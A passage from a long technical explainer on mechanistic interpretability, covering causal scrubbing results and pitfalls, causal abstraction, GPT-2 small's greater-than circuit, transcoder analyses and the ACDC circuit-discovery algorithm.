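| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% |

A more detailed explanation usually scores lower, because it allows more replacements and has more ways to be wrong. One run of the last hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs. Scores are therefore easiest to interpret when the two explanations being compared are equally detailed. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score from 88% to 93%, which is good evidence that the model performs it. But nobody could have told from the 88% alone that something was missing.

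The choice of baseline also makes these results look better. The model's predictions are extremely confident, so shuffling the labels produces a very large loss. Only 26% of the test strings balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. The full explanation had a higher loss, 1.22. If that program were the baseline, the best score in the table would fall from 93% to about 48%, and the last would be below −100%.

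Redwood acknowledged the problem but still thought the result was meaningful, because much of the loss came from overconfidence that simply rescaling the output could reduce. The accuracy figures give this view some support, since after scrubbing with the last hypothesis the model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The explanation had captured something real about the model, but much less than a reader would infer from the 72% figure.

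### Induction heads

Redwood's other test case was induction heads, which continue repeated patterns and already had a widely accepted explanation. Redwood's example used the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". If "Dursley" has occurred once and the text reaches "urs" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

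In the usual account, this takes two heads in different layers. A previous token head in the first layer copies information about "urs" to the position of "ley". The induction head in the second layer can then match the current "urs" against this copied information, find "ley" and pass it to the output.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood, points out that Anthropic had defined the term in two ways. One definition described this mechanism in two-layer models, and the other how a head behaves on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head can behave this way without using that mechanism, so its behaviour alone does not show how it works.

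In *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, Redwood's team studied two induction heads in a language model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. On web text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160. When the researchers gave the two heads input from unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213, which they used as the baseline. A score of 100% therefore meant recovering the full difference of 0.053.

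The researchers tested the inputs to the heads' queries, keys and values separately, then applied all three sets of replacements together. Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what information it copies from them.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
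| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads keep their full, unexplained behaviour in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Version 2, with three heads treated in the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Version 4, with some exceptions in how the previous token head behaves | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

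The textbook mechanism accounts for about a third of what these heads contribute. Induction heads look for a repeated token, but they also use the tokens before it. For example, an earlier "urs" is a better match for the current "urs" if "D" precedes both. Three of the first-layer heads often attended to every earlier copy of the current token. Because all the copies have the same embedding, this has almost the same effect as attending to the current token alone, and version 4 uses this.

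Version 3 has the highest score, 91%, because it leaves four heads alone instead of explaining them. Version 4 scores five points lower but explains more, so the team preferred it.

Some of the people who wrote Anthropic's paper on induction heads had roughly predicted the textbook mechanism's low score when Redwood described the experiment and asked them to guess the result. They evidently did not consider that mechanism a complete explanation.

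Later research has also found more variety among induction heads than the textbook account describes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) developed a related Redwood method for testing whether a behaviour depends only on a given set of paths, and used it to refine the explanation of induction heads. Saanum (2025) studied a much larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on text where several different tokens had earlier followed the same token. Some induction heads favoured the first of these successors, others favoured the last, and some were influenced by the tokens that came before.

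### The IOI circuit under a stricter test

The circuit for indirect object identification had kept 87% of the logit difference in the original study, so it looked like a better explanation than the textbook account of induction. Variengien, who had helped find the circuit, scrubbed it in two ways, using 100 prompts. In both tests, the parts of the model outside the hypothesis received a sentence with the same template but random names.

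In the first test, the MLPs received the correct sentence through every route. This matched the original team's claim, since the team had not studied the MLPs. Among the attention heads, only those in the circuit received correct information, and only at the positions and through the queries, keys and values that the circuit specified. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original.

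In the second test, Variengien removed the MLPs' free access, so only the direct connections between heads kept the correct information inside the circuit. The exceptions were places where the circuit takes in information from the rest of the model. For example, the name movers could still receive the names through the first layer's MLP, and the duplicate token heads could use any route from the embeddings. This left a logit difference of 0.83, or 22%.

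These percentages are shares of the original logit difference, where 0% means no preference for either name. They can be compared with the 87%, but not directly with the loss recovered in the other experiments. Variengien gave two reasons for the drop. First, replacing values with those from another sentence did more damage here than replacing them with averages. Second, causal scrubbing restricts the routes between heads as well as the choice of heads. In the original test, any head in the circuit could receive the correct output of any other head in the circuit, whether or not the explanation included that connection.

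The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test and 64 in the second. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is about six points, so the difference between 50% and 22% is not just noise. But the averages are a poor guide to individual prompts. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would have preferred the wrong name on about a fifth of the prompts in the first test and more than a third in the second.

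Some of this variation existed before the scrubbing, since the unaltered model's logit difference had a standard deviation of about 30% of its mean. Variengien did not know where the rest came from but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small. The random replacements probably contributed too, because each result depends on which names the algorithm draws.

Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many other paths also mattered and could not be described briefly. The scores lowered Variengien's opinion of the explanation, but Variengien did not think they seriously undermined the paper's claims. That seems right for the claims about what particular heads do, which rest on separate experiments, but it is harder to accept for the claim that the paper explained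 most of the behaviour.

### How a false explanation can score 100%

If an explanation is right, the replacements it allows should not increase the model's average loss, so a low score means the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A high score is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because a false explanation can still correctly predict the average loss.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, using Redwood's software and teaching material from REMIX. They built small programs whose workings they knew and tested true and false explanations of them. The method often did well. For a program that adds four digits, they tested all 24 possible orders of addition. The scrubbed loss was zero for the correct order and equivalent orders, and it rose as the proposed order got further from the correct one.

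Causal scrubbing failed on another program, which adds up a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. Suppose a researcher thinks the program ignores this last number. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the number at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which reduces the error to 0, and a quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, which raises it to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

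Scheurer and colleagues called this cancellation. It is more likely when the original model performs poorly, because the replacements can then improve some answers while making others worse. They recommended checking the loss on each input as well as the average, and Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing so. The IOI circuit also looks considerably worse when one measures its difference from the full model on each prompt.

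Redwood used averages because some of what a model does on a particular input is noise, and a researcher who wants to know why the model performs well may not care about explaining that noise. But an average can hide mistakes that cancel out.

A false explanation can even score above 100%, by adding information that the model doesn't have. In an example from Redwood's appendix, a model is asked for the last binary digit of a scrambled number, which it can't work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it declines to answer and scores 0.

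Suppose someone proposes that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. The algorithm tests this by swapping each hard round for another round with the same supposed output. Half the time, the replacement is an easy round in which the model happened to guess the digit that is correct in the hard round, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points. If the two kinds of round are equally common, the average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, even though the explanation is completely wrong.

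An explanation can also score higher by omitting a component that hurts the model's performance. If an explanation of the IOI task omits the negative name mover heads, scrubbing may remove their effect and make the other heads seem to explain more than they do. A similar problem arose with Redwood's parenthesis model. Splitting the third head's input into separately sampled pieces should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. Separate sampling had diluted misleading signals that would otherwise have arrived together, and the researchers did not count the higher score as an improvement.

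The choice of data limits what the method can detect. If two features always occur together in the dataset, an explanation based on the wrong one will pass. If no other input has the property that an explanation relies on, the algorithm has nothing to swap in. Results on one kind of text may not hold for another. Redwood's explanations of induction heads recovered less of the loss when tested on all tokens instead of the chosen subset.

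An explanation can also be correct but less specific than its author thinks. If it labels part of a model "sorts the list," the test doesn't show which sorting method that part uses, because it checks only the part's output. Splitting the explanation into smaller steps makes the test stricter.

Redwood suggested addressing some of these failures by letting an opponent add detail to an explanation to change its score. The opponent could then expose something important that the author had left out. This would deal with the guessing game and the negative heads, but Redwood did not know how to combine explanations that divided the model in incompatible ways.

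A more basic difficulty was how to interpret the scores. A few months after publication, one of the authors said it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew how. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right. But with scores as low as Redwood's, it was unclear whether the explanations were mostly right with some details missing or too incomplete to be useful. Deciding between these requires a standard for how complete an explanation needs to be, which the formula doesn't provide.

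### Changing the answer on purpose

Researchers at Stanford had been developing a different test, called causal abstraction, since about 2020. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces it to studies of how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both methods treat an explanation as a simplified graph and test it by moving internal values between inputs, but in causal abstraction the researcher changes the model and the explanation together and checks whether their answers still agree.

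In the toy model with three numbers, the input (2, 1, 4) gives "no". A researcher using causal abstraction could replace B's value with the one from (3, 5, 1), where the second number is high, and make the same change in the explanation. The explanation now gives "yes", and the model should too. Causal scrubbing would not make this replacement on its own, because it swaps only values that the explanation treats as equivalent. It tests whether those swaps leave the answer unchanged, while causal abstraction can also test whether a change has the predicted effect.

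The false explanation of the faulty adding program would fail this comparison, because the totals it predicts never match the program's. But causal abstraction is not stricter in every respect. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that each approach accepts some explanations that another rejects. Because causal scrubbing treats every route through the model as a separate copy, it can mix inputs in combinations that the Stanford algorithm can't produce.

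In practice, both methods check only the final output, so an explanation can include invented steps as long as they don't affect that output. The full theory of causal abstraction rules this out by also requiring the intermediate values to match, but this is harder to test because the researcher must know how the model represents each value.

A reader asked Redwood why it did not also make swaps that should change the model's behaviour. A Redwood researcher thought this might be a good idea but worried that such swaps could put the model in situations unlike any in its data, so that a correct explanation might fail the test. The concern is reasonable, but a similar one applies to causal scrubbing itself, which may combine dozens of unrelated inputs in one run.

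### What researchers still use

Few people have used causal scrubbing in its full form. In a later review, Shlegeris still thought it the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour someone has explained, but said it was moderately annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that several people had used it successfully on very small models, and that an explanation of how one such model does modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, had held up quite well. The low scores on language models became one reason Redwood's leaders stopped this research.

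Some readers thought the method was too strict about what counts as a circuit. A Redwood researcher answered that if an explanation really describes a model's structure, it is hard to see how the allowed swaps could cause much damage. This is a good reply for explanations meant to be complete, but it matters less for those that claim to cover only an important part of the mechanism. Most published circuits are easier to defend as partial explanations.

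Researchers now tend to test such claims separately instead of looking for one number. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. It applied them to six published circuits. One of these, for completing the documentation of Python functions, passed the last test. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they matched the model, so a good match did not guarantee that every connection was needed.

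Other parts of Redwood's approach have become ordinary practice. Researchers routinely replace internal values with those from another prompt and report what share of the original behaviour remains. They also use benchmarks to compare circuits on shared tasks. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models*, an online catalogue of tests with code for running them, includes causal scrubbing alongside activation patching. It warns that patching scores depend on the ablation method and the choice of prompts, and that they can't show that a set of components is the only one that would work.

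The theory has moved towards the Stanford approach. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents that approach as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability and treats causal scrubbing and activation patching as special cases. This makes it easier to see what different tests have in common, but researchers still have to choose the data, the replacements and the measure of success. Those choices had a large effect on Redwood's scores.

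## A circuit from the residency: how GPT-2 small compares years

Given the words "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small must predict the next two digits, and any number above 32 makes sense. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu worked out much of how it does this as part of REMIX. They and Variengien presented the result in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. The MLPs, which the IOI study had not analyzed, do most of the computation in this task.

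### A task with many right answers

Hanna and colleagues generated their sentences from a template, "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with 120 nouns for things that take time, such as "war", "pilgrimage" and "marriage". GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps common years such as 1700 whole. They left out the years it keeps whole, because the model would hardly ever have seen "17" followed by "00". They also dropped the first and last remaining start year of each century so that every sentence had at least one right and one wrong answer.

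IOI has one right name and one wrong one, so a difference between two logits can measure it. Here dozens of answers may be right. The researchers therefore added up probabilities on each side of the start year. If YY is the start year and p_y is the probability of the ending *y*, then

probability difference = Σ p_y (for y > YY) − Σ p_y (for y ≤ YY)

Suppose after the 1732 sentence the model gives a total probability of 0.85 to the endings 33 to 99, 0.05 to the endings 00 to 32, and 0.10 to tokens that are not two-digit numbers. The probability difference is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. If disturbing a component changes the first two totals to 0.70 and 0.20, the probability difference falls to 0.50, so the component was responsible for 0.30 of the original 0.80.

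A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without comparing anything. To rule this out, the researchers also measured cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. On 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely ending was always valid. The probabilities dropped again 15 to 20 years after the start year, possibly because the model had learned how long wars and pilgrimages tend to last.

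Each sentence also had a corrupted version in which the start year ended in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Almost any two-digit ending is valid after 1701, so a component that receives information from the corrupted version should raise the probability of years that are too early for 1732, which lowers the score. Only the start year differs between the two versions, so the swap isolates the information about that year.

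### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a component matters, but not whether it affects the answer directly or only through other components. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the IOI study, distinguishes these cases.

It works because every component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream. A researcher can replace one term in the sum that one component reads, or in the final sum that becomes the logits, and leave the same term alone elsewhere. To test the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits, the researcher would:

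1. Run the model on the 1732 sentence and record every component's output.
2. Do the same for the 1701 sentence.
3. Take the final sum from the 1732 run and replace MLP 10's term with the one from the 1701 run. MLP 11 also reads MLP 10's output, but it keeps the original.
4. Convert the new sum into probabilities and compute the probability difference.

A large drop shows that MLP 10 affects the answer directly. Testing longer routes requires some recomputation. To measure what an attention head contributes through MLP 10, the researcher replaces the head's term only in MLP 10's input, recomputes MLP 10, and passes the new output to both MLP 11 and the logits.

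Wang and colleagues had held the other attention heads fixed but recomputed the MLPs, so one head's effect on another through an MLP counted as direct. This was convenient because their circuit was made of heads. For the year task, Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as a separate node.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Redwood turned path patching into a general test. In their version, a hypothesis lists the paths from input to output that matter, and implies that all others do not. As in causal scrubbing, each path gets its own copy of the input. Take a network whose first layer adds f₀(x) to its input x, and whose second layer adds f₁ of that sum. Written out in full, it computes

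G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four copies of x are identical. Someone who thinks the second layer makes no use of f₀ is claiming that only the path from x₃ is unimportant. Replacing x₃ with a different input, and leaving the other three alone, should then leave the output unchanged. The score for a hypothesis is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change from corrupting the unimportant paths) / (average change from corrupting all paths)

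The Redwood team usually measured the size of the change on each input before averaging, so that increases and decreases wouldn't cancel out. The method is a special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claim about what the information on a path means, so it needs only two inputs per run. It tests what the team called localisation, which means finding the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour without considering what those parts compute.

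Even as a test of localisation, path patching tests only whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If several identical components determine an answer by majority vote, any majority of them will reproduce the answer, and a hypothesis that omits the rest will still get a perfect score.

### Seven heads and four MLPs

Researchers number GPT-2 small's layers and heads from 0, so MLP 11 is the last MLP and head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9. Hanna and colleagues started by patching the direct path to the logits from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

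Because MLPs cannot read directly from the earlier "32", the researchers next traced what each MLP relied on. MLP 11 relied mainly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relied on six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

All seven heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year. To see what they copy, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens that output alone would score highest. When the start year is 32, the heads' outputs score "32" above every other token in the vocabulary. Since 32 would be a wrong answer, the heads evidently supply the start year for the MLPs to compare against.

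The researchers then compared what each MLP favours and how much performance fell when they corrupted its direct route to the logits or its routes through later MLPs:

| Component | Endings its output favours | Drop by direct route | Drop through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Follows the start year, without favouring later years | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
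| MLP 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after the start year | Not reported | Impossible, as it is the last MLP |

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the original sentence to the circuit's paths and the corrupted version to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, or about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −36.6%, presumably because the circuit was still working, but on the year 1701, and so raised the probability of years that were too early.

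The 89% figure is strong evidence that most of the relevant information passes through the circuit, but it is a ratio of two averages, so it could hide errors that cancel out. The isolated circuit also draws a sharper line at the start year than the full model does, with a cutoff sharpness of 8% compared with 6.0%.

The main circuit also begins halfway through the model, with heads that receive the full original sentence. In an appendix, the researchers found that the values these heads copy come from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. The extended circuit scored 71.5%, almost as much as the shorter one. But the researchers left the heads' queries uncorrupted and did not trace them, so the study does not fully explain how the heads find the start year.

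### How the MLPs might compare numbers

Hanna and colleagues looked for the comparison first in the MLPs' inputs and then in the MLPs' neurons. They reduced the inputs to the two dimensions with the most variation and found the start years in order along a curve, somewhat like a number line. The embeddings of the two-digit tokens already had this order, except for 02 to 09, which formed a separate cluster.

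There is little evidence that the model uses this number line to compare years, although it would be an obvious way to do so. Removing those dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. When the researchers erased all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Either the model relies on some less obvious encoding or it has other ways to get the number.

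The neurons were more informative. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. A neuron's direct effect on the score of ending *z* when the start year is *y* is therefore roughly

effect(y, z) = a(y) × w(z)

where a is its activation and w is a fixed set of weights on the possible endings. No single neuron can perform the comparison, because the start year changes only the strength of its effect, not which endings it favours over others. A sum of neurons can. If one neuron favours endings above 20 and is active for start years around 20, and another does the same for 50, the cutoff in their combined output moves with the start year.

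Path patching each neuron in MLP 10 showed that most had almost no effect. The ten most important together produced a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one. Some neurons have simple effects. For example, the fourth most important favours late years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the score of every ending when the start year is in about the last ten of the century, when few valid answers remain.

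*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) studied the same MLP using a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study confirmed that head 9.1 passes information about the start year to MLP 10. It also found that a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching this took many more neurons. The most important features were active for start years in a certain range and favoured the years that followed, much like the two neurons above.

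The description is still incomplete, because even the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP. The researchers ranked the features by how much their activity varied between prompts, and including the 24th sharply reduced performance.

### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

If the circuit compares numbers in general, it should also handle other sentences. Hanna and colleagues tried several, again varying the two-digit number YY. The table's last column gives the share of performance that remained when they kept only the year circuit.

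| Prompt | What GPT-2 small favours | Share kept by the year circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correctly | 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Higher prices, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
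| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, wrongly | The model uses other components |

For the list of numbers, adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the share to 90.3%. The model seems to reuse the circuit and extend it when the context requires it.

The circuit also favours larger numbers when the prompt gives no reason to, which is the best evidence about what kind of mechanism it is. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, but the model still favours later years for its start, using the same components. Hanna and colleagues also gave the model random sequences of four-digit numbers, where any continuation would have been reasonable. After short sequences it mostly continued with larger numbers, again through this circuit, and the preference faded only as the sequences approached 20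 numbers. The model seems to count upwards by default when it sees numbers of this form.

Independent work supports this. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used path patching on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. Keeping only the MLPs and two attention heads, 9.1 and 8.8, preserved 72.8% of the behaviour. Both heads belong to the year circuit. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compared the components that GPT-2 small uses for 12 tasks, also found the year and price versions of greater-than almost indistinguishable.

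Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The heads might pass the start year to a lookup table in the MLPs, which would return the years the model has memorised as later. The model fails on "17YY is smaller than 17", which makes a general ability seem unlikely. But the same mechanism works for wars, prices and lists, so it is more than a set of memorised sentences.

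### What was explained and what was only located

The study located the behaviour well and explained part of it. It showed which components carry the start year, which ones turn it into a preference for later years, and how neurons that cannot compare numbers individually can do so together. It did not establish why each neuron activates for particular start years, or why the circuit responds to some sentences and not others. Those questions matter most for predicting, without running a prompt, whether the circuit will misfire on it.

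Later research has also cast doubt on some of the circuit's boundaries. Hanna and colleagues had found the right region of the model but included too many connections. The circuit failed all three of the strict tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, and about half of its connections could be removed without making it less faithful. But it was more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

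In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) checked the connections without patching, by calculating how much each component contributes to the next in an ordinary run. They set aside the embeddings and layer 0, which contribute heavily to almost everything. For each of four claims from the study, at least one of the components named in the claim typically ranked among the top four remaining contributors.

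The individual links varied widely. Of the six heads that supposedly feed MLP 8, head 5.5 ranked second among 60 components and head 8.8 ranked 31st. The low rank of head 8.8 does not refute its link, since a small contribution can still have a large causal effect, but it fits the finding that many of the circuit's connections are dispensable.

The details may not carry over to other models either. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models that use about a billion parameters for each token and do the task almost perfectly. In each, Xu disabled the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the sentence to the start year. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, about five in OLMoE, and less than one in OLMo 1B, although OLMo 1B's preference for later years weakened. In OLMoE, disabling a group of heads that attend to the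 previous token lowered accuracy slightly more. Xu's experiments on this task covered only attention heads, so the MLPs of these models could still resemble one another.

Researchers, including the developers of ACDC, have still used the circuit as a reference answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* uses it to grade AI agents that do interpretability research. Its answer key groups MLP 8 with the MLPs that perform the comparison, although Hanna and colleagues found no preference for later years in MLP 8's output. The key also includes head 6.1, which the team had added only for the list of numbers. An agent that correctly separated MLP 8 from the other three could therefore lose marks.

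### The same task with cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder extends the transcoder to a whole model. Each feature reads the input to one layer's MLP and helps reproduce the outputs of that MLP and every later one. A computation spread over several MLPs, like this one, may then show up as a single feature. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt.

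To draw such a graph, researchers first build a local replacement model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this model as one that replaces the MLPs with the features and fixes the attention patterns at their values on the prompt. Error terms add back whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot explain why the heads attend to the start year, a question Hanna and colleagues had also left open.

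In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, used the year task to check circuit tracing against a known answer. Its team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The transcoder was a rough copy of the model, with a token accuracy of 59%. The team drew a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten most likely endings. It then varied the start year to see which endings each feature favoured.

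The results broadly agreed with the original study. Information flowed from the start year to the end of the sentence, and the most influential features favoured larger numbers. In ordinary text, one of these was active before the larger numbers in lists of dates, prices and percentages, which fits the earlier finding that the circuit also handles prices. Another responded to a later date even when it was in Roman numerals. The analysis did not require the corrupted sentences and step-by-step patching that Hanna and colleagues had needed.

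Many features resembled a comparison less closely than MLP 10's neurons did. The feature that contributed most to the ending "18" mainly favoured endings above 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another affected the answer only for start years from 6 to 14, and a third only for a start year of 11. One fairly influential feature worked against the task by favouring small numbers after small start years.

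Goodfire also found features that had no counterpart in the original study. One favoured even endings after odd start years. It was also active in ordinary text just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so the team interpreted it as a general signal for opposites. Another favoured multiples of five. Hanna and colleagues could hardly have found these features with their main measure, probability difference, because it doesn't change when probability moves between two valid endings, such as from 21 to 20 after 1711.

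The features that respond to only a few start years make the mechanism look more like a lookup table, but this could be a result of how Goodfire selected them. It took them all from a prompt with the start year 11, so features specialised for 11 were bound to appear. The team suspected that other start years have similar features. The 2024 transcoder study instead ranked features by how much they varied over 100 start years, and found ones that covered wider ranges.

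Goodfire also reported that what a feature favoured in the year task did not always match the text that activated it most strongly. Goodfire ranked features by their calculated contribution and reported no experiments that switched them off. The replication is therefore good evidence that many partial preferences add up to the comparison, as Hanna and colleagues proposed, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small itself relies on a signal for opposites when it chooses a year.

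## Automating the search for circuits: ACDC

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by starting at the model's output and patching one connection after another to see which ones mattered. Hanna and colleagues found the year circuit the same way. The work was slow, but many of the decisions were routine enough to automate. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, is a program that makes them.

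### What it owed to Redwood

Conmy worked at Redwood from 2022 to 2023 and built a prototype there with Du soon after finishing the IOI study. In *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, Conmy credited the ideas to discussions with Variengien and Steinhardt, who had both worked on the IOI study. The prototype used Redwood's in-house software. On IOI sentences, with a threshold of a 7% change in the logit difference, it found the name movers, one S-inhibition head and part of the induction mechanism.

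The idea therefore came from the IOI project, and REMIX helped turn it into a research paper. Conmy and colleagues stated that four of the five of them did part of the work at Redwood, although none listed it as their affiliation. Besides Hayman and Du, they thanked Lawrence Chan, who had worked on causal scrubbing, for suggesting experiments. They also thanked Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, for the name. Three other organisations provided the computing power. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) say in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, that much of the work took place during REMIX.

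### The part of the work that it automates

Conmy and colleagues compared several earlier circuit studies and found that all followed the same routine. The researchers chose a behaviour, wrote prompts that produced it and picked a metric. They decided how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads and MLPs or into single neurons. Then they patched connections to remove as many as they could, and often repeated the process with different prompts. Finally, they worked out what the remaining parts did.

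ACDC automates only the patching. The user still has to supply the prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, the metric and the level of detail. The result is a list of connections with no explanation of what they do.

Even so, this can save a lot of work. Every component reads from the residual stream, so all earlier components connect to it. When Conmy and colleagues divided GPT-2 small into MLPs and attention heads, with separate queries, keys and values for each head, they got about 32,000 connections.

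### How the algorithm decides

ACDC needs a measure of how much the model's predictions change when it cuts a connection. It normally uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two sets of probabilities:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

Here P(y) is the full model's probability for the next token *y*, Q(y) is the probability after some cuts, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

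Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. If the cut model gives each name 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the cut model instead gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, the divergence is about 0.04. This second cut model is better at the task than the original, so a rule that maximised the logit difference would favour it, but the KL divergence still penalises it for differing from the original.

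The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start at the output node. Choose one connection into it, replace the value on that connection with the corrupted value, and compute the average KL divergence from the full model.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, cut the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
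4. Repeat this for the other connections into the same node, then move back to the next node, until no connections remain to be tested.

If G is the full model, H is what remains of it so far, and H_new is H with one more connection cut, the rule is to make the cut when

D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

The rule considers only the additional damage from each cut, so many small losses can add up to a large one.

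Causal scrubbing inspired this procedure, and Conmy and colleagues describe each step as a very simple causal scrubbing test. Each step tests only whether a connection matters, not what information it carries. All the cut connections take their values from the same corrupted prompt, so the algorithm doesn't need the separate copies of each route that make full causal scrubbing take so much computation.

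### An example with five connections

In a small hypothetical model, two attention heads, A and B, both read the input and write to the output, and the input also connects directly to the output. Both heads copy the right name, and either alone works almost as well as both together. Cutting A→Output raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.04, cutting B→Output raises it to 0.06, and cutting both raises it to 0.90. Cutting Input→Output always adds 0.01. Cutting Input→A has the same effect as cutting A→Output, because A then passes on only corrupted information, and the same is true of B.

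With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm might test A→Output first. Cutting it raises the divergence by 0.04, so the algorithm removes it. Cutting B→Output as well would raise the divergence from 0.04 to 0.90, so that connection stays. Cutting Input→Output adds only 0.01, so the algorithm removes it. The algorithm also removes Input→A, which no longer leads anywhere, but Input→B has to stay. The resulting circuit runs from the input through B to the output.

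If the algorithm tests B→Output first, it cuts that connection and has to keep A. The threshold matters too:

| Threshold | Circuit if it tests A first | Circuit if it tests B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | All five connections | All five connections |
| 0.02 | All except Input→Output | All except Input→Output |
| 0.05 | Input→B→Output | Input→B→Output |
| 0.1 | Input→B→Output | Input→A→Output |
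| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |

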